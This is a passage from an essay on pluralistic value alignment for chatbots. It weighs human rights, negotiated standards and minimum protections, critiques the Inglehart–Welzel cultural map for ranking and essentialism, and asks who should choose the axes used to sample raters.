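Using human rights as the standard raises difficulties, several of which Gabriel discusses. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave many questions unanswered, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot. Codes of AI ethics don't resolve these difficulties. A 2019 review of 84 codes found that they shared principles such as fairness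 and privacy but disagreed about what these meant, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

A more basic objection is that the consensus is weakest where a minority most needs protection. A developer can't defend the young man by appealing to an agreement that many of his compatriots reject. Gabriel accepts that designers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even popular ones. But such a constraint depends on a moral judgement rather than agreement, and the developer should say so. The veil of ignorance supports the judgement, since someone who didn't know whether he would be the gay son or his disapproving father would have good reason to want the son protected. Critics can reply that the thought experiment already assumes that people are free and equal, which is part of what they dispute.

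Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. They want developers to justify these standards to everyone with a stake, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This helps the young man because he is a party to the agreement in his own right, whereas a scheme that represents cultures counts him only as part of his zone. They would let groups run separate systems when these have little effect on outsiders, so a religious community could have a chatbot that followed its teaching on prayer or diet. But many of the agreements would be hypothetical, so somebody would have to estimate what people would accept, and might attribute their own values to everyone else.

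A floor of protections that raters cannot override is easier to defend if it is short. Protecting users from violence, persecution and exposure of their private information still leaves raters a great deal to decide, whereas a floor that settled every dispute over sex and religion would make the global sample pointless. On abortion, a floor could rule out lying about medical facts or revealing a woman's question to others, but it could not decide the moral question, because people who accept the same rights disagree about whether a fetus has them.

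### Does the map rank cultures?

Dervin, Moloney and Simpson (2020), in *Intercultural Competence in the Work of Teachers*, criticise the map for potential racism and for cultural essentialism, the assumption that all members of a culture share a fixed nature. They argue that the map's generalisations stigmatise countries in the Global South and the former Soviet Union and present them as inferior to mostly white, Christian, European ones.

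Some of the map-makers' language supports the charge of ranking. Besides the World Values Survey's phrase about moral progression, Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book describes the "retarding influence of tradition" and calls societies with strong self-expression values "humanistic". Lundgren gives an example of how this can affect the way answers are interpreted. In one set of surveys, over 60% of people in five Arab countries strongly agreed that democracy is better than any other form of government, a higher share than in any other region. Inglehart and Pippa Norris warned that this might be lip service, because people in Muslim societies were less supportive of gender equality and gay rights. Lundgren still credits the surveys with producing evidence that can contradict prejudices about other cultures.

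Inglehart and Welzel deny that modernisation means becoming Western, and cite East Asia's rapid growth and Japan's long life expectancy. They also say that the process is neither inevitable nor irreversible. Values moved the other way in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. This is a good answer to the charge that the map treats cultures as fixed, but not to the charges that it treats the members of a culture as alike or that it ranks cultures. Someone can believe that every culture can reach the top right corner and still consider that corner superior.

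A developer can use the map for sampling without ranking countries by their position on it. Reversing both axes would put Pakistan near the top right and Sweden at the bottom left, but neither this nor rotating the map would change the distances between countries, so a sample chosen by distance would stay the same. The developer would be ranking countries again if they reported a model's move to the right as an improvement, or told raters from the lower left that their views are less developed.

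An East–West split has no built-in direction of progress, but it is more essentialist than a continuous map. A country moves on the map when its people change their minds, but it stays Eastern or Western whatever they think. The label also doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. A note on the book series that includes Dervin (2024), *Interculturologies*, describes the division as "largely imaginary and political". That description is reasonable for a division of the whole world, but somewhat too strong for the psychological differences between Americans and East Asians, some of which are well supported.

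### Who should choose the axes?

Reversing the axes doesn't change the questions they summarise. According to Lundgren, the items about national goals come from surveys that Inglehart ran in the US and Western Europe in the 1970s to find out how younger generations there differed from their parents. The map's makers later wanted to explain democracy. In the abstract that Rudnev reproduces, Bomhoff and Gu attribute to them the claim that a flourishing democracy requires self-expression values. Neither the surveys nor the work on democracy was meant to determine whose preferences should shape a chatbot.

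Other starting points would produce other axes. Gabriel mentions Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophical tradition which holds that a person is a person through other people. None of the ten questions covers this directly, although it might well affect whether someone prefers the response about duty. A developer could ask people in each zone which questions divide them and which prompts they care about, then test whether their suggestions predict choices between responses better than the original ten do. The test is needed because a question can be important to people without affecting how they judge a chatbot.

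Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, so the best-organised communities may get the best results. Developers can pay participants and provide interpreters, but they can't easily create a local organisation where none exists. The company that sells the chatbot also has a conflict of interest if it has the final say over the questions. Gabriel asks for a process that is fair, inclusive and specific enough to guide design, and leaves open whether its members should represent individuals or states. Individuals seem the better choice, because a government that persecutes gay people would be unlikely to send anyone to speak for them.
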